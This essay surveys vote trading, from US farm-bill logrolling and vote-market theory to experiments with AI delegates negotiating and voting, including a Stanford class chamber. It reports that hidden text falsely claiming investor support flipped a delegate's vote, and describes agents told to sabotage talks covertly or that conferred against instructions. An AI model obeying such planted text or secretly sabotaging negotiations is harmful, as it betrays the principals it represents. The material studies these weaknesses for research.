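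If each pair of the three regions is equally likely to form the majority, each region can expect an average of two thirds, the same as when the majority changes every year. The comprehensive package gives each region 1 for certain, so all three would choose it in advance.

This reasoning fails if each region's own project is worth only 3. The comprehensive package then leaves every region with −1, which is worse than the average from a majority of two because it adds another bad project. Kenneth Shepsle and Weingast showed in *Political Preferences for the Pork Barrel* (1981) that such a package can still appeal to politicians even when the projects are wasteful, because politicians get credit for money spent in their districts, including money that economists would count as a cost.

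The final votes in 1977, 2008 and 2018 fit this account well. But in 2013 the House passed the separate farm programmes by only eight votes. Weingast's argument depends on members not knowing who will be left out, and by 2013 they could make a good guess. If votes follow party lines, members of the minority party know they will be left out, and members of the majority have less reason to insure themselves.

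### Parties as long coalitions

Parties can also hold a trade together. In an unpublished 1989 paper, *Why Parties?*, Thomas Schwartz described a party as a long coalition, one that stays together over many votes instead of forming again for each bill. John Aldrich developed the idea in a 1995 book of the same name. If A and B form a party and agree to vote together on everything, they get 3 each every year and never have to look for a new partner. But they have to turn down offers from C that would give one of them more in a given year. Party leaders can help by giving loyal members better committee seats and support at election time.

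In Gilat Levy's *A Model of Political Parties* (2004), voters believe a politician who runs without a party only if she promises the policy she likes best. A party can credibly promise any policy that its members could not change without making one of them worse off.

For example, a farm politician might want subsidies and no food stamps, while an urban politician wants food stamps and no subsidies. Neither could credibly promise both programmes if they ran alone. If each cares more about getting their own programme than about stopping the other, they can credibly promise both as a party, because dropping either one would hurt a member. But Levy finds that parties make this difference only when policy has more than one dimension. If politics is about a single question, such as how high taxes should be, politicians running independently could bring about any policy that parties can.

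This fits the beginning of the farm deal, which Ferejohn describes as an alliance between urban and rural Democrats. Their party had a reason to keep both sides of the trade together, which helped the deal hold at first. Later, many rural seats, especially in the South, moved to the Republicans, and the trade had to cross party lines. The Republican Party could offer its farm members support without food stamps, which helped to break the deal.

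### How to measure trades that nobody admits to

The farm deal was unusually public. Legislators often have good reason to hide a trade, since voters may object if their representative supported a bad bill in return for a favour. Stratmann (1995), in *Logrolling in the US Congress*, studied votes on which trading among farm, city and labour interests had already been reported, and concluded that such agreements were widespread. Trades that nobody has reported are much harder to find.

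Guerrero and Matter (2016), in *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*, tried to do this for more than 9 million votes over 40 years in both chambers. They began with votes that one side won easily. A single member's vote is worth little in these cases, so they assumed that members voted sincerely and used those votes to place each member on a scale of political positions. From these positions, they estimated how likely each member was to vote for any other bill.

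They then looked at votes decided by five votes or fewer. If a member voted for a bill she would normally oppose, they counted this as a possible favour to the bill's sponsors. A possible favour became a possible trade if one of those sponsors had done the same for her, and if each seemed to value their own bill more than they disliked the other's. To check whether these patterns could be due to chance, they simulated 10,000 networks in which members departed from their usual positions at random.

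| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Members who traded | 140 (37%) | 538 (31%) |
| Bills affected | 173 (6.0%) | 228 (2.1%) |
| Votes traded | 810 (0.07%) | 4,114 (0.05%) |
| Share of traded votes that crossed party lines | 63% | 42% |
| Traded votes per partnership | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Index of reciprocity above chance | 0.019 | 0.008 |

The index is 0 if favours are returned no more often than chance would predict and 1 if all are returned, so the excess over chance is small, although statistically significant. Trading fell sharply in both chambers in the most recent and most polarized congresses. The partnerships also seem to have been short. A typical pair traded about two votes in total, roughly one in each direction, which is far from a durable coalition.

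However, this method would miss the farm deal almost completely. Guerrero and Matter acknowledge that it doesn't detect trades inside packages and may miss many of the people in a deal between groups. A successful farm bill is a package that passes easily, so their method would treat a city member's vote for crop subsidies as sincere. Their numbers are useful evidence about one-off exchanges on close votes, but they probably understate the amount of trading and aren't evidence that durable trades are rare.

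Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini (2023), in *Logrolling in Congress*, used friendships instead. They studied the House from 2005 to 2015 and treated two members as connected if they had graduated from the same school or university within four years of each other. Because the House often votes several times on the same bill, such as on amendments, they could test whether a member's vote changed when most of her connections took a different position on another vote about that bill. This helps rule out the possibility that the member and her connections simply had similar views about the bill.

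Connections influenced votes, but much less than party leaders did. The influence of connections was about 55 times as strong when a vote mattered neither to the member's party nor to her main policy interest as when it mattered to both. This is what one would expect if members give away the votes they care about least.

Battaglini and colleagues then counted how often a member voted with a connection on subjects that were important only to the connection. Members who received this support returned it more than 90 per cent of the time. Exchanges were also more common between members who shared another trading partner. Trading made members more likely to get a promotion, such as a committee chair or a place in the party leadership, but it didn't make them better at getting their bills passed.

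The 90 per cent figure is weaker evidence of trading than it sounds, because two members of the same party will often vote the same way on subjects that only one of them cares about, even without a promise. The comparison of votes on the same bill is more convincing, but members might also follow a friend's lead because they trust her judgement. Neither study includes data on promises, so neither can show how often members break them.

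### What AI delegates could reproduce

Repeated dealing would be the easiest part of this trade for AI delegates to reproduce, and they might do it better than members of Congress. They could trade every week instead of every five years, so the next round would count almost as much as the current one, and a delegate would rarely gain by breaking a promise. Delegates could also keep perfect records, but each record would have to follow the principal, or a principal could break a promise, switch to a new delegate and start again with a clean reputation.

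They could also combine two measures in one vote, as Congress did in 1973. If they could make enforceable promises, they could reward weak supporters of a deal for staying in it. Lazrak and Zhang (2025), in *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency*, analyse a committee that votes on a single reform whose total benefits exceed its costs. Members can promise each other money or favours that depend on the result.

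Suppose three voters value the reform at 10, 1 and −4. It would pass by two votes to one, but the opponent could offer the weak supporter 3 to defeat it. Both would gain, since the weak supporter would get 3 instead of 1 and the opponent would lose 3 instead of 4. The strong supporter can prevent this by promising the weak supporter 3 if the reform passes. The weak supporter would then get 4 from the reform, and offering her more than that would leave the opponent worse off than if the reform passed.

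Lazrak and Zhang prove that there is always a set of promises that no group can profitably break up, as long as nobody can withdraw a promise without the beneficiary's consent. Without this condition, the outcome may be unpredictable. The proof addresses outbidding, but only for a single reform and for voters who know what everyone wants. It doesn't show that the same majority would survive the next vote, and the farm deal had to survive about ten renewals.

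Legislators may accept a comprehensive package because they can't tell who would be left out of a smaller one. Delegates would find this uncertainty harder to reproduce. A delegate that could search millions of possible coalitions might be fairly sure that its principal would be in the majority, and would then have less reason to support a broader package as protection against being left out.

Congress's own procedures also helped the trade last. Committees could keep rival packages from coming to a vote, and the Senate's rules forced the majority to negotiate with the minority. AI delegates that could propose anything at any time would have neither protection unless someone built both into the voting system. A supermajority rule would be fairly easy to add. Giving someone control over proposals is riskier, because they could also use it to pass unpopular measures.

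Party discipline would also be difficult to copy. Members of Congress may stay loyal partly because they want a promotion, and Battaglini and colleagues suggest that vote trading signals loyalty. A delegate has no career of its own, so one that only served its principal would accept a better offer once the gain was clearly worth more than the lost trust.

The farm deal also depended on how Congress represents people. Farmers are few, but they matter a lot to the members who represent rural districts and states, and those members have many votes to trade. If each citizen had one delegate and one vote, the people on fewer than 500,000 subsidized farms would have very little to offer the 40 million people who receive SNAP. Food aid recipients would still be a minority and need allies, but they would probably look elsewhere.

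## A classroom legislature of personal AI agents at Stanford

In 2026 a class at Stanford's Graduate School of Business let AI delegates trade votes while the students they represented watched. Andrew Hall, a political economist who runs a research lab called Free Systems, taught the class. He hopes delegates could follow politics for people too busy to do it themselves. In *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), he says this might give a small and fairly extreme minority less control over school boards and city councils.

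Hall, Piper Fleming (the class's technical assistant) and Madeleine Mayhew (its course assistant) described the experiment in Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*. The agents traded votes for tokens, so the economic theory of vote markets gives some idea of what skilled traders would have done.

### Training the agents

Thirty undergraduates first voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without being told that their answers would later serve as a test. In class, each student then discussed their views with an AI system, and Fleming's software saved the answers in a file. The student's agent received this file, word for word, as part of its instructions. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, without retraining, so all of an agent's information about its student came from the file.

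The agents matched their students' votes 62 per cent of the time. Free Systems compares this with the 50 per cent expected from coin flips, but a harder test would be a comparison with an agent that ignored its student and always voted with the class majority. If those majorities averaged 62 per cent, that agent would also have matched 62 per cent of the students' votes.

Two agents got all ten right. One student had noticed that the questions kept repeating subjects, so she asked for ten that would be difficult and controversial for her. The other told Claude to argue with his answers. Free Systems put the odds of two perfect scores from coin flips at 1 in 4,600, though for thirty agents they are closer to 1 in 2,500. If every agent had a 62 per cent chance on each proposal, two or more would get perfect scores about 3 per cent of the time. Some agents were therefore probably better than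 others, but two cases are too few to tell whether either student's method was the reason.

An accuracy of 62 per cent is too low for close votes. Suppose that 18 of the 30 students support a proposal and that errors are equally likely in both directions. The expected number of agents voting for it is 18 × 0.62 + 12 × 0.38, or 15.7, so a clear majority becomes almost a tie. Trading makes the problem worse, because an agent that exchanges a vote on one proposal for a vote on another has to be right about both, which would happen only 38 per cent of the time at this accuracy.

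Some students also found that they didn't know what they thought until Claude suggested it. One asked his agent what it had assumed about him, and it answered that he wanted companies to be transparent but didn't want to restrict them. He agreed, although he had never told it that. Others felt that Claude was doing their thinking for them.

### Three proposals and a hundred tokens

The following week, each agent entered a virtual chamber with 100 tokens. The agents had to vote on the three proposals that had divided the students most in the survey. They could make public statements and offer each other tokens for votes. Once an agent accepted a deal, the software cast its vote as agreed, even if the agent later tried to vote differently. Each student could read their own agent's reasoning on a private screen but couldn't change its instructions or veto a deal.

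On every turn, each agent saw the full history, the current vote count, the offers it had received and the deals others had made. It therefore had much of the information it needed to work out which votes mattered.

One agent used the market well by selling its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spending the proceeds on the other two. The student finished with the most tokens in the class and thought this trade reflected what he wanted better than any other part of the session. The agent's instructions didn't include this strategy. Free Systems suggests that the agent may have combined its general picture of the student with the rules of the chamber, or that the result may have been a fluke.

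Other agents did much worse. One voted against all of its student's preferences, failed to make any deals and gave no clear reason. Another changed sides on the proposal its student cared about most. She suspected that she had told it what she believed but not how strongly. A third sold its vote on every proposal. The most common odd behaviour was spending tokens to buy votes from agents that were already going to vote the buyer's way.

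Tokens allow some exchanges that direct vote trading doesn't. Suppose agent A wants B's vote, B wants C's, and C wants A's. No two can swap directly, but each can sell a vote to one agent and use the tokens to buy a vote from the other. With dozens of issues and millions of principals, this would save agents a lot of searching for a partner who has the vote they want and wants the one they offer.

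### Why no price clears the market

An ordinary market settles on a price at which people want to buy as much as others want to sell. Casella and Macé use an example to show why this fails for votes. Ann, Alex and Bob are choosing by majority vote between a library and a swimming pool. The library is worth 12 to Ann and 10 to Alex, and the pool is worth 30 to Bob. Without trading, the library wins two to one, although the pool is worth more in total.

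Bob could pay Ann and Alex 13 each for their votes, and all three would be better off than with the library. But he needs only one extra vote to control the decision, so he has no reason to buy two.

| Price of a vote | Bob | Ann and Alex | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30 | Won't buy | Both want to sell | No buyer |
| Between 12 and 30 | Wants one vote | Both want to sell | Two sellers for one buyer |
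| Between 10 and 12 | Wants one vote | Alex wants to sell, and then so does Ann | Two sellers for one buyer |
| Below 10 | Wants one vote | Neither wants to sell | No seller |

At a price of 11, for example, Ann would rather keep her vote and have the library. But Alex is happy to sell, and once Alex has sold, Bob has two votes and Ann's is worthless. Ann then wants to sell at any price above zero. Unlike the value of a loaf of bread, the value of her vote depends on what Alex does.

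Hiding which side each voter is on doesn't solve the problem. Anyone who holds two of the three votes controls the result, so the third vote is still worthless to its owner.

### One buyer ends up with a majority

In *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012) find a price by letting voters choose at random between buying and selling. They require supply and demand to match only on average. If too many voters end up buying or selling, a random draw determines who trades.

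In the example, the price is 6. Alex offers her vote, Bob tries to buy one, and Ann flips a coin to decide whether to sell or buy. If Ann offers her vote, she and Alex compete for one buyer, so she has an even chance of receiving 6, and Bob wins whichever vote he buys. If she tries to buy, she and Bob compete for Alex's vote, so she has an even chance of paying 6 for a library worth 12 to her. Either choice is worth 3 to her on average, so she is willing to decide by coin flip.

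Bob gets control three quarters of the time and Ann gets it the rest. The average value of the decision to the three voters rises from 22 to 28. But if the pool were worth only 15 to Bob, they would all still behave the same way and the average would fall to 16.75. The market gives control to someone who cares a lot, even if the others together care more.

Casella and colleagues prove that a similar equilibrium exists for any odd number of voters, each equally likely to be on either side. Everyone offers to sell except the two who care most, who either sell or try to buy enough votes for a majority, since fewer would give them no control. Whenever votes are traded, one of these two decides the issue alone.

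This is usually bad for a large group. The buyer always gets their way, but everyone else has only an even chance of agreeing with the buyer. Under majority rule, each person's own vote gives them a slightly better than even chance of getting the outcome they want. The table applies the formulas to groups of different sizes. The last column shows the ratio of the buyer's stake to the average voter's stake above which the market does better than majority voting.

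| Voters | Chance of getting one's way under majority rule | Average chance when one buyer decides | Buyer's stake needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 66.7% | 1.5 times the average |
| 31 | 57.2% | 51.6% | 4.5 times the average |
| 1,001 | 51.3% | 50.05% | 25 times the average |

The result is no better if everyone knows who is in the minority. Casella and Turban, in *Democracy undone. Systematic minority advantage in competitive vote markets* (2014), find that only the voter with the strongest preference on each side tries to buy votes. In a large electorate, the minority then wins about half the time, however small it is.

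Laboratory experiments support much of this. Casella and colleagues had people buy and sell votes in a computerized market where everyone could see the offers. Prices started higher than predicted and fell as people gained experience. One person gained a majority less often than the theory predicted, but this became more common with practice, reaching 80 per cent in the later rounds of the small markets. The groups' total benefit was very close to the prediction.

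In another experiment, with a minority of two voters and a majority of three, Casella, Palfrey and Sébastien Turban compared an open vote market with bargaining between the two groups' leaders. In the open market, the minority won too often and the groups did worse than under majority voting. When leaders bargained, the minority won too rarely, but trading still improved on majority voting. A bloc of delegates might therefore do better by appointing one negotiator than by letting every member sell separately.

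The theory depends heavily on the rule that half the votes plus one decides everything. Casella and Macé describe work by Xefteris and Ziros on systems where each side's influence is proportional to its votes. If voters don't know one another's preferences, trading in such a system leaves everyone at least as well off on average. An experiment also found gains, although some people lost in the long run.

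### Paying agents that already agree

Under this theory, the chamber's most puzzling behaviour, buying votes from allies, can make sense. Ann sometimes tries to buy Alex's vote, although they both want the library, because Alex might otherwise sell it to Bob. Casella and Turban's buyers also buy votes from their own side. In the Stanford chamber, a deal fixed the seller's vote permanently, so paying an ally could have protected a narrow majority.

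Paying an ally would make sense only if the ally might have changed sides and the change could have affected the result. Several students noticed during the session that the agents didn't seem to consider this when making payments. Free Systems suggests that the agents may not have understood majority voting well enough to know whose vote mattered, or may have reasoned badly under pressure. A stronger model might do better, so the failure is weak evidence about what AI delegates in general can do.

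The chamber also didn't closely match the theory's assumptions. Buyers in the model can spend as much as they like, while each Stanford agent started with 100 tokens. An agent would have needed fifteen votes besides its own to control a vote among thirty, and could have paid fewer than seven tokens for each. It could also save tokens for a later proposal, whereas Casella and colleagues consider one decision at a time.

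### Positions without priorities

Free Systems concludes that an agent needs to know not only how its principal would vote on each issue, but also which issues are worth fighting for, what the principal would give up to win on them, and what the agent must never agree to. Almost none of the students had given their agents this additional information. Part of the problem was that the survey asked for ten yes-or-no answers and the test rewarded agents only for matching them. An agent could get a perfect score and still trade away the vote its student cared about most.

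The tokens were also a problem because they had no use outside the chamber. An agent with any preference about the last proposal should have refused to sell its vote for tokens that would soon be useless. If every agent reasoned this way, tokens would buy no votes on the last proposal, so no agent would have a reason to collect them on the one before, and trading would never start. Apart from the class leaderboard, the market worked only because some agents accepted payment they couldn't use. Direct vote exchanges avoid this problem because both sides get something they want.

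A community experiment in California that June used real money. In Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, residents of a temporary village created 82 AI personas that helped distribute $10,000 over ten rounds. Each persona estimated how much good each additional amount of funding would do for a project, and a program combined the estimates to allocate $1,000 in grants per round. Unlike the Stanford survey, this method collected the strength of preferences directly. But the personas didn't trade votes, and the residents didn't confirm the final allocation before the system recorded it. The experiment shows that agents can produce such estimates, but not how accurate the estimates are or how agents would use them in bargaining.

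Hall wanted to run the legislature twenty more times, varying the rules, but the class moved on to designing its own tests of AI models, as described in Free Systems' *An army of citizens building evals*. The fifteen final projects in Free Systems' *Teaching the New Loop* include a game in which one AI tries to persuade a council of others to adopt a selfish policy, but not a second session of the legislature. The lab did give AI agents real budgets that autumn, but for advertising. *Building a fully automated political ads agency* (Bohrnsen, 2026) describes four AI-run agencies that each had $100 a week to attract newsletter subscribers.

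### Changing a delegate's vote without paying for it

Hall had already found that a delegate can get a vote right and still be easy to mislead. He built one for himself and asked it about a proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks connected with its AI. It recommended voting no, for the reasons he would have given. Then he hid text in the proposal falsely claiming that large investors supported it, and the delegate changed its recommendation to yes. According to Free Systems, he found a way to do this in about ten minutes.

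He also built an agent to imitate ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote. With the right instructions, it agreed with ISS on more than 90 per cent of 35 proposals, but small changes to the wording of the instructions noticeably affected that rate. The agent was harder to influence than one without the ISS principles, but it still reversed its position on a proposal about diversity reporting at Disney after Hall added a passage claiming support from major investors.

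An outsider who misleads a delegate may be able to break up a coalition without offering anyone a better deal. Suppose regions A and B have agreed to support each other's projects, but the agreement isn't binding yet. If an outsider, C, persuades A's delegate that B's project has changed, A may withdraw. Enforcing deals in software could make things worse if C misled a delegate into signing a bad one. Hall recommends using AI as one adviser among several and not letting it cast votes alone.

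Delegates can also make the same mistake. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) reports that during Japan's February 2026 election, five AI models from three companies overwhelmingly told voters with left-leaning views to support the Japanese Communist Party. Hall told Gilson that major news organizations had blocked the models from reading their articles, while the party's newspaper was freely available. Agents with different principals could form a bloc in this way without bargaining.

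Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* describes agents that conferred when they weren't supposed to, so the researchers couldn't tell real agreement from one model influencing the rest. The live vote count in the Stanford chamber may have encouraged similar influence among its agents. One member of the Free Systems lab built a system that makes three agents commit to their predictions before they can see each other's. Secret commitments would be hard to combine with vote trading, since a buyer needs to know how others plan to vote.

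### Whether the chamber could have formed a coalition

The experiment provides little evidence about whether a coalition of AI delegates would last. With only three proposals, two agents had very few chances to help each other, and the session ended too soon to show whether they would do it again. Even if the same sixteen agents had won all three votes, that could have been because their students agreed.

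The chamber also removed most of the ways a coalition can fail. Software carried out every accepted deal, so no agent could renege. Outsiders could make a better offer before a deal but not afterwards, and agents had no way to renegotiate if the vote count changed. A test of durability would have the same agents meet repeatedly, with new proposals each time and agreements that eventually expired. It would also give outsiders time to look for coalition members willing to leave.

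In an earlier project, Hall did hold repeated sessions. He gave a group of Claude agents different goals and personalities and a fixed supply of tokens to divide, too small to satisfy them all, and encouraged them to write a constitution. After twelve sessions the constitution had grown from under 200 words to almost 10,000, and the agents spent nearly all their time debating amendments to their procedures. They wrote that they might have created loopholes they could no longer track. Free Systems doesn't describe any lasting alliance among them. The agents represented invented characters, so the result shows only that more meetings don't necessarily produce more agreement on policy.

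Using tokens may make lasting coalitions less likely. The farm and city members of Congress had to keep coming back to each other for votes. An agent with tokens can buy a vote from whoever will sell it for the fewest tokens, and owes the seller nothing afterwards. This makes individual deals easier but gives an agent less reason to stay with the same partners.

A longer experiment would also have to account for people changing their minds. In a discussion with readers on the Free Systems site, Hall said that his students were unusually interested in this kind of work, and that researchers needed to find out whether ordinary people would train an agent and keep retraining it. If they wouldn't, their agents could keep honouring a bargain those people no longer wanted.

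## Experiments in which language models negotiate over several issues

The Stanford agents had only three proposals to trade over. In other experiments, language models have bargained over more issues, often with secret scores that show exactly what each side gained or lost. A coalition of AI delegates would need three abilities. In the example of the three regions, A's and B's delegates have to find the joint gain from supporting each other's public works projects, assemble a majority for both projects, and keep that majority together when C offers A or B a better deal. The experiments test some of these abilities much better than others.

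### The 2023 negotiation games

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classroom exercise in which six parties negotiate over five issues in a large project, such as an airport. Each party has a secret score for every option and a minimum total score that it will accept. A deal succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the company that proposes the project and the party that provides its budget. About 55 of the 720 possible deals meet these conditions.

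Language models played all six parties. They took 24 turns in total, and then the company's agent made a final proposal. With the best instructions, GPT-4's final proposal satisfied at least five parties in 81 per cent of games and all six in 33 per cent. GPT-3.5's best results were 20 per cent and 8 per cent, and roughly a fifth of the deals its agents suggested fell below the proposing agent's own minimum.

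GPT-4's success depended heavily on its instructions. Its success rate fell from 81 to 60 per cent when the researchers stopped asking it to work out what the other parties wanted. The rate fell to 45 per cent when they used the best instructions but also asked it to calculate its score for every recent proposal.

These games mainly tested whether agents could find a joint gain. Abdelnabi and colleagues compared the final proposal with each party's secret minimum rather than putting it to a vote, so a deal could succeed even if one party would have held out for more. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its failures are no longer good evidence about what AI delegates can do.

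The researchers also told one agent to sabotage the talks by isolating another party. They instructed it to push for deals that its target would oppose and others might support. They found that this agent could draw the others into a coalition against the target, although nobody had told the others to exclude anyone.

### Trading books for a hat

Logrolling is easiest to see between two agents. In the game Deal or No Deal, two players divide books, hats and balls, and neither knows what the items are worth to the other. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to play this game. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of giving it correct answers to copy.

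In each of four training rounds, the negotiator had 400 conversations with a partner that ran on the untrained version of the same model. The researchers used these conversations to train a second model to predict how well a negotiation would end if the negotiator gave a particular reply. They then trained the negotiator to give replies that the second model scored highly. The negotiator earned nothing without a deal, and it earned less for slower deals.

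In one example, the agents have three books, one hat and two balls to divide.

| | Each book | The hat | Each ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the trained agent | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Value to its partner | 0 | 6 | 2 |

Before training, the agents talked for eleven turns without reaching a deal. They had told each other enough to find a good one, but they kept recalculating their scores and lost track of which share was whose. After training, the agent asked what its partner wanted most, then offered it the hat and one ball, keeping the three books and the other ball. The partner accepted on the fourth turn. Each side got 8 points, for a total of 16, the highest possible. Any division that gives the books to the agent and the hat to its partner has the same total, because a ball is worth 2 points to either side.

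Jiang and colleagues compared 300 pairs of conversations from before and after training. The model logrolled, or traded across item types, in 72.3 per cent of conversations before training and 80.3 per cent after. Its ability to close deals improved much more. On new versions of the game, its average score rose from 0.52 to 0.70, where 1 means an immediate deal worth half the most it could get.

The training produced a similar change in a job interview game with five issues. The recruiter's agent conceded on an issue the worker cared about, while holding firm on issues that mattered more to the recruiter, in 79.7 per cent of conversations, up from 52.0 per cent. In one case, the agent raised the salary from 30 to 45 and left the other four terms unchanged.

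Training also made the agent less likely to reveal the values of its items (57.0 per cent of the Deal or No Deal conversations, down from 71.3 per cent) and more likely to use what its partner had revealed. This is a sensible way to earn points against an open partner. It might work badly if every delegate did it, because delegates can't find a trade if nobody says what they care about. The experiment didn't test this, since the trained agent always faced an untrained one.

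### Good offers that nobody accepts in time

A trade is useful only if the delegates agree to it before the vote. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) studied this problem in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, with two agents playing a hiring manager and a job candidate. They negotiated over issues such as salary, signing bonus, holidays and start date. On some issues their interests conflicted, on others they wanted the same thing, and the rest allowed trades that would benefit both.

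The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate, counted as if they were speaking aloud at 150 words a minute. In half of the negotiations, they learned the time limit only at the start. In the other half, they also saw how many seconds remained at every turn. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal, and each figure is based on 300 negotiations.

| Model | Knows only the time limit | Sees the time left |
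|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 31.3 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0 | 3.7 |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the version used in ChatGPT at the time, did badly here but could clearly negotiate. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the clock with a limit of five to nine turns, it reached a deal in 98 to 100 per cent of negotiations. Its first offers also had almost exactly the same combined value to the two agents whether or not it could see the time left. The main difference was that the other agent was far more likely to accept an offer when it could see the clock.

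Some of the figures are low because GPT-5 reasoned so much before each message that a typical negotiation had only two or three messages.

Delegates wouldn't need to speak aloud, but the same problem appeared without simulated speech when time limits were shorter. With 30 seconds, the ChatGPT model reached a deal in 1 per cent of negotiations without a countdown and 84 per cent with one. With 60 seconds, the figures were 83 and 96 per cent. It always reached a deal in both conditions only when it had two minutes or more. With simulated speech, a short reminder at every turn to act with urgency worked better than the countdown.

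All the models in the table date from 2025, so the exact percentages matter less than how much they depended on small changes in the set-up. Telling the agents to keep track of the time themselves raised the ChatGPT model's rate from 1.7 to 35.7 per cent but slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's. If principals chose their own delegates, the system would contain many different models, and one instruction might not suit them all. A package that needs everybody's consent would be hardest to pass. If ten delegates each had an independent 98 per cent chance of accepting in time, the chance that all ten did so would be only 82 per cent.

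### Four votes out of five

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated over twenty projects in a row. Each project had five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible packages. The agents took turns proposing a package, and the others voted on it without seeing one another's votes. The first package to get four of the five votes passed. If none passed within fifteen rounds, the game ended without a deal.

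One of the five agents had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. In every game, between seven and ten packages met the minimums of the other four, so those four could always outvote it. But they needed all four votes, so any one of them could block a deal by holding out. Buchanan and Tullock expected this problem under rules close to unanimity. Sarker and colleagues made it harder by telling one or two of the four to refuse acceptable offers until the others seemed unlikely to improve them.

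After each game, the agents rated how much they trusted one another, and they carried only these ratings into the next game. The agents generally spotted the saboteur quickly. In the games with two hard bargainers, they trusted the saboteur least in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments by the fifth game.

Identifying the saboteur helped little by itself. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a deal for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast when agents chose their own criteria for rating one another. The advice told agents how to use the ratings when proposing and voting. Each figure comes from 200 games and could easily be off by 5 to 10 percentage points.

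| What agents had | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 47.0 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Ratings | 47.0 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 45.0 |
| Ratings and advice | 47.0 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 68.5 |
| Random ratings and advice | 46.5 | 33.5 | 46.5 | 55.5 |

Grok improved most, from 45.5 to 68.5 per cent, but only when it had both the ratings and the advice. To test whether the advice worked just by improving the ratings, Sarker and colleagues took ratings that Grok agents had formed without the advice and gave them to Grok agents that had it. In the games with one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on how the agents had produced the ratings. The agents without advice had therefore formed ratings good enough to reach more deals, but had not used them to do so.

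In games with two hard bargainers where the agents had ratings, about 90 per cent of Gemini's failures and up to 48 per cent of Grok's included a near miss. One of the four honest agents proposed a package that all four could accept, but a hard bargainer voted against it along with the saboteur. The agents' private reasoning shows that the hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, but it noticed in only 0.8 per cent of these cases that the saboteur's opposition made its own vote pivotal. Some agents reasoned that the package was going to fail anyway, so their vote didn't matter. The Stanford agents that bought votes from their own allies seem to have had similar trouble working out whose vote would decide the result.

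The ratings did change how the agents tried to build a majority. Without ratings, they designed at most 13 per cent of the analysed proposals to pass without a particular agent's vote. With ratings and advice, the share was between 41 and 52 per cent. Leaving an agent out is useful when it is a saboteur, but an honest principal who is hard to please can look much like one. Under one rating method, most of the low-trust ratings that affected Gemini's votes were of honest hard bargainers.

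Other models had much less trouble. Without any ratings, DeepSeek V4 Flash reached a deal in 94.5 per cent of games and GPT-5.4 Mini in 95.5 per cent. Sarker and colleagues concentrated on Gemini and Grok partly because these two had more room to improve. The near misses are therefore a weakness of particular models and don't show that language models in general can't assemble a majority.

A high agreement rate can also mean that agents are accepting bad deals. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 Mini reached a deal in 99.5 per cent of games, but in about two thirds of those deals at least one agent accepted less than its minimum, which left its principal worse off than with no deal. With reasoning on, this happened in about 15 per cent of GPT-5.4 Mini's deals, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's result is the best evidence here that agents can gather the votes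 for a package without leaving their principals worse off.

### Writing a coalition agreement

In countries where no party wins a majority, parties often govern together under an agreement that covers most areas of policy. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) simulated the talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. They trained three versions of Google's Gemma 3 model on the manifestos of the three parties that formed the real government, N-VA, CD&V and Open Vld.

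The party agents negotiated over 22 policy areas. After they stated their positions, another agent, playing the formateur (the politician who leads coalition talks), drafted a compromise and revised it over four rounds. This agent ran on the model trained for N-VA, the largest party, because the formateur usually comes from the largest party.

Van Mulders and colleagues ran the simulation three times and compared about 2,600 provisions with the agreement that the parties adopted in 2019. Of these provisions, 9.9 per cent were fully present in the real agreement and 35.9 per cent were partly present, a total of 45.8 per cent. The match was 75 per cent for education and 28 per cent for finance and the budget.

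It is hard to say how impressive this is. The real negotiators started from the same manifestos, so a random selection of manifesto promises would also have matched part of the agreement. Gemma 3 is also much newer than the agreement, which might have been in its training data. About 29 per cent of the simulated provisions had no basis in any manifesto, including a target of spending 1.15 per cent of national income on education. A delegate that signed such an agreement would commit its principal to things that nobody had asked for.

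Another 13.7 per cent of the provisions combined competing promises from different manifestos. Van Mulders and colleagues classify these as logrolling, but merging two promises into one provision is often a compromise. In a logroll, a party might give way on housing to win on energy, and the classification doesn't show whether any such trade took place. About 59 per cent of the merged provisions were at least partly present in the real agreement, compared with 53 per cent of the provisions taken unchanged from one party's manifesto.

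The simulation didn't test whether agents could assemble a majority, because the researchers had chosen the three parties in advance and no rival coalition could form. In early trials, a drafter (formateur) without party training favoured the more moderate parties, even though it had figures for each party's voting power. The N-VA version followed those figures more closely. The choice of a supposedly neutral drafter can therefore shift the terms of a package, even if the drafter isn't trying to exploit its control over bundling.

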